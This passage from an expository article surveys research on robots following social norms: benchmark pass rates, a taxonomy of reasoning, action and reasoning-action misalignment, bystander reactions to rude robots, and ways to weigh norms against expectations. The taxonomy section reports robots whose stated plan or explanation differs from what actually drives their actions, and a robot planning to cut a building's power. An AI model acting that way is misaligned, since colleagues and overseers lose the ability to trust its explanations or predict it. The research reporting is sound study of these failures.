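| The goal only | 20.3% | 24.7% |
| The goal and the type of norm | 34.5% | 43.9% |
| The goal and the exact rule | 50.6% | 63.8% |

When given only the goal, the models reached it in 67.4 per cent of trials, but without prompting they never followed the norm by washing a dish after using it or returning a shared object. They may have treated the task as finished once they reached the goal, in which case they had learned the norm but didn't treat it as part of the task.

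In a further test with Gemini 3 Pro, adding general norms from a large database barely changed how often the model followed the relevant one (24.5 per cent, against 21.6 without them). Describing the relevant objects and people, without mentioning any norm, raised the figure to 67.1 per cent. The model apparently had enough information about norms but failed to identify what in the scene made one apply. This gives designers a reason to improve how a robot identifies the relevant details of a scene before giving it a longer list of rules.

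Stating the rule increased a different kind of failure, in which the model gave up the goal to follow the norm or broke the norm to reach the goal, from 6.8 to 21.9 per cent of all trials. Newer models may do better, but the high scores in Kim and colleagues' tests don't settle whether they do, because their robot received the household rules.

### Faults in reasoning, in action and in the fit between them

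General-purpose robots, which take instructions in ordinary language and attempt almost any task, can violate people's values at several points. In September 2026, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, separated three kinds of misalignment:

- In reasoning misalignment, the plan itself is wrong, as when a robot works out how to switch off a building's power outside scheduled maintenance.
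- In action misalignment, the plan is fine but the movement is not. A robot told to pick up a bag of chips grips it so hard that it crushes them.
- In reasoning-action misalignment, the two disagree. The robot states a sensible plan and does something else, or does the right thing for the wrong reason.

Sinha and colleagues present an argument and a research agenda but no experiments. Kim and colleagues scored attempts and results separately, which gives some idea of how often such faults occur. Gemini 4 Argon attempted an appropriate response in 82 per cent of the episodes that involved several people's wishes but passed only 62 per cent, so many of its failures came after a reasonable decision. With the older married couple, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 137 of 150 episodes, but the judge approved its attempted response in only 134. At least three passes must therefore have come from luck, a wrong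 reason or a mistake by the judge.

Explanations are also less useful when a robot's stated reasoning doesn't match what drives its actions. Model reconciliation assumes that the reason a robot gives is the one that produced its plan. But a robot run by a large neural network might say it took the detour because of rubble when something else led it there. Its colleague would correctly learn that there is rubble in the building but misunderstand why the robot took the detour, and would then predict its next move wrongly.

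### Different cultures, divided teams and bystanders

Norms vary between cultures, and a rule about serving elders first would puzzle some families. Zhao and colleagues warn against treating their test as a universal standard. One response is to give the robot local rules, and the reversed Seollal episodes suggest that current models can follow them. But people have to write those rules, and they tend to leave out the ones they find obvious, just as the tourist did not mention the river.

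Even people from the same place can disagree. *Where Norms and References Collide* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants read that someone cooking tells a robot, "Hand me the spatula." They chose which object the robot should hand over, given norms such as cooking with clean tools. Agreement was fairly high for some norms and much lower for others.

Competing wishes are also difficult for robots. Every model that Kim and colleagues tested had its lowest pass rate in episodes with several people, where the best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 77 per cent. *RobotValues* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) examines conflicts between values, using 8,707 generated household scenes. In one, a robot finds water on a hallway floor and a woman crying beside it. The robot can mop up the water first, for safety, or comfort her first. Ten small models used in robotics tended to favour safety and fitting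 in with people's routines over privacy.

When Han and colleagues told the models to prioritise a value they would not have chosen themselves, the models picked a matching action only 13 to 25 per cent of the time. Random choice would have scored about 20 per cent. Extra training raised one model's score from 18 to 78 per cent. Language models generated both the scenes and the reactions of the people in them, so the study shows whether a robot follows a stated priority, not whether real residents would approve of the result.

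Adding up everyone's preferences is a common way to settle such conflicts, but it can treat a minority badly. Suppose driving through the treatment area would cause a medic 5 units of inconvenience, but would save each person waiting for the robot 2 units compared with taking the side passage. If two people are waiting, the total saving is 4 units, so the robot should take the side passage. If three are waiting, the saving is 6 units, so the robot should drive through, even though this would disturb the medic just as much. A norm against entering treatment areas protects the medic however many people are waiting, which is a strong argument for keeping some norms as constraints.

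Designers seldom ask bystanders what they want, though a robot's behaviour affects them too. In *The experience of humans' and robots' mutual (im)politeness in enacted service scenarios*, Kaptelinin, Bensch and colleagues (2024) put 24 students in the role of bystander. Each sat beside another customer, played by a researcher, while a remote-controlled Pepper robot waited on them. The customer and the robot were each either polite or rude, and the students rated all four combinations from 1 to 5.

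| Customer | Robot | Robot's behaviour was justifiable | Robot's behaviour was socially acceptable | Onlooker felt comfortable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rude | Rude | 3.2 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Polite | Rude | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| Rude | Polite | 4.1 | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| Polite | Polite | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.2 |

The students found a rude robot much easier to justify if the customer had been rude first, but they still rated it well below a polite one, and they were least comfortable when both were rude. A robot that was rude back would be following a norm of reciprocity that people recognise, but it would make everyone else in the room uncomfortable. The participants were taking a course on human-robot interaction and had programmed the same type of robot, so other customers might react differently. Later work by some of the same researchers, discussed above, found that politeness does not make up for a robot's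 mistakes.

### Combining norms with expectations

A considerate robot can still surprise people. If the search robot avoids the treatment area by taking the side passage, its colleague sees it leave the obvious route for no apparent reason. Sinha and colleagues point out that a robot that never harms anyone can still seem unsafe to people who can't predict what it will do. Alongside work on the robot's values, they recommend explanations and legible, predictable movement.

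A robot can combine the approaches by first using norms to rule out plans, then weighing task cost against expectations among the rest. Once the rule excludes the detour, the search robot compares 12 for the corridor with 11 + 2α for the side passage, where α is the reconciliation weight. It takes the side passage if α is below 0.5 and the corridor if α is above 0.5.

The robot can improve on both options by telling the colleague about the rubble. The colleague will then expect the side passage, so the robot doesn't have to mention the medics or the narrow passage. If conveying one fact adds c to the total, the side passage with a message comes to 11 + c, which is lower than the corridor's 12 when c is below 1.

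This order of priority fails when the norms leave the robot with no plan. If the corridor and the side passage both collapsed, the robot could reach the room only through the treatment area. A designer could rank the rules in advance so that the robot may disturb the medics to reach a casualty but may not run into them. The robot could also stop at the entrance and ask the medics to let it through.
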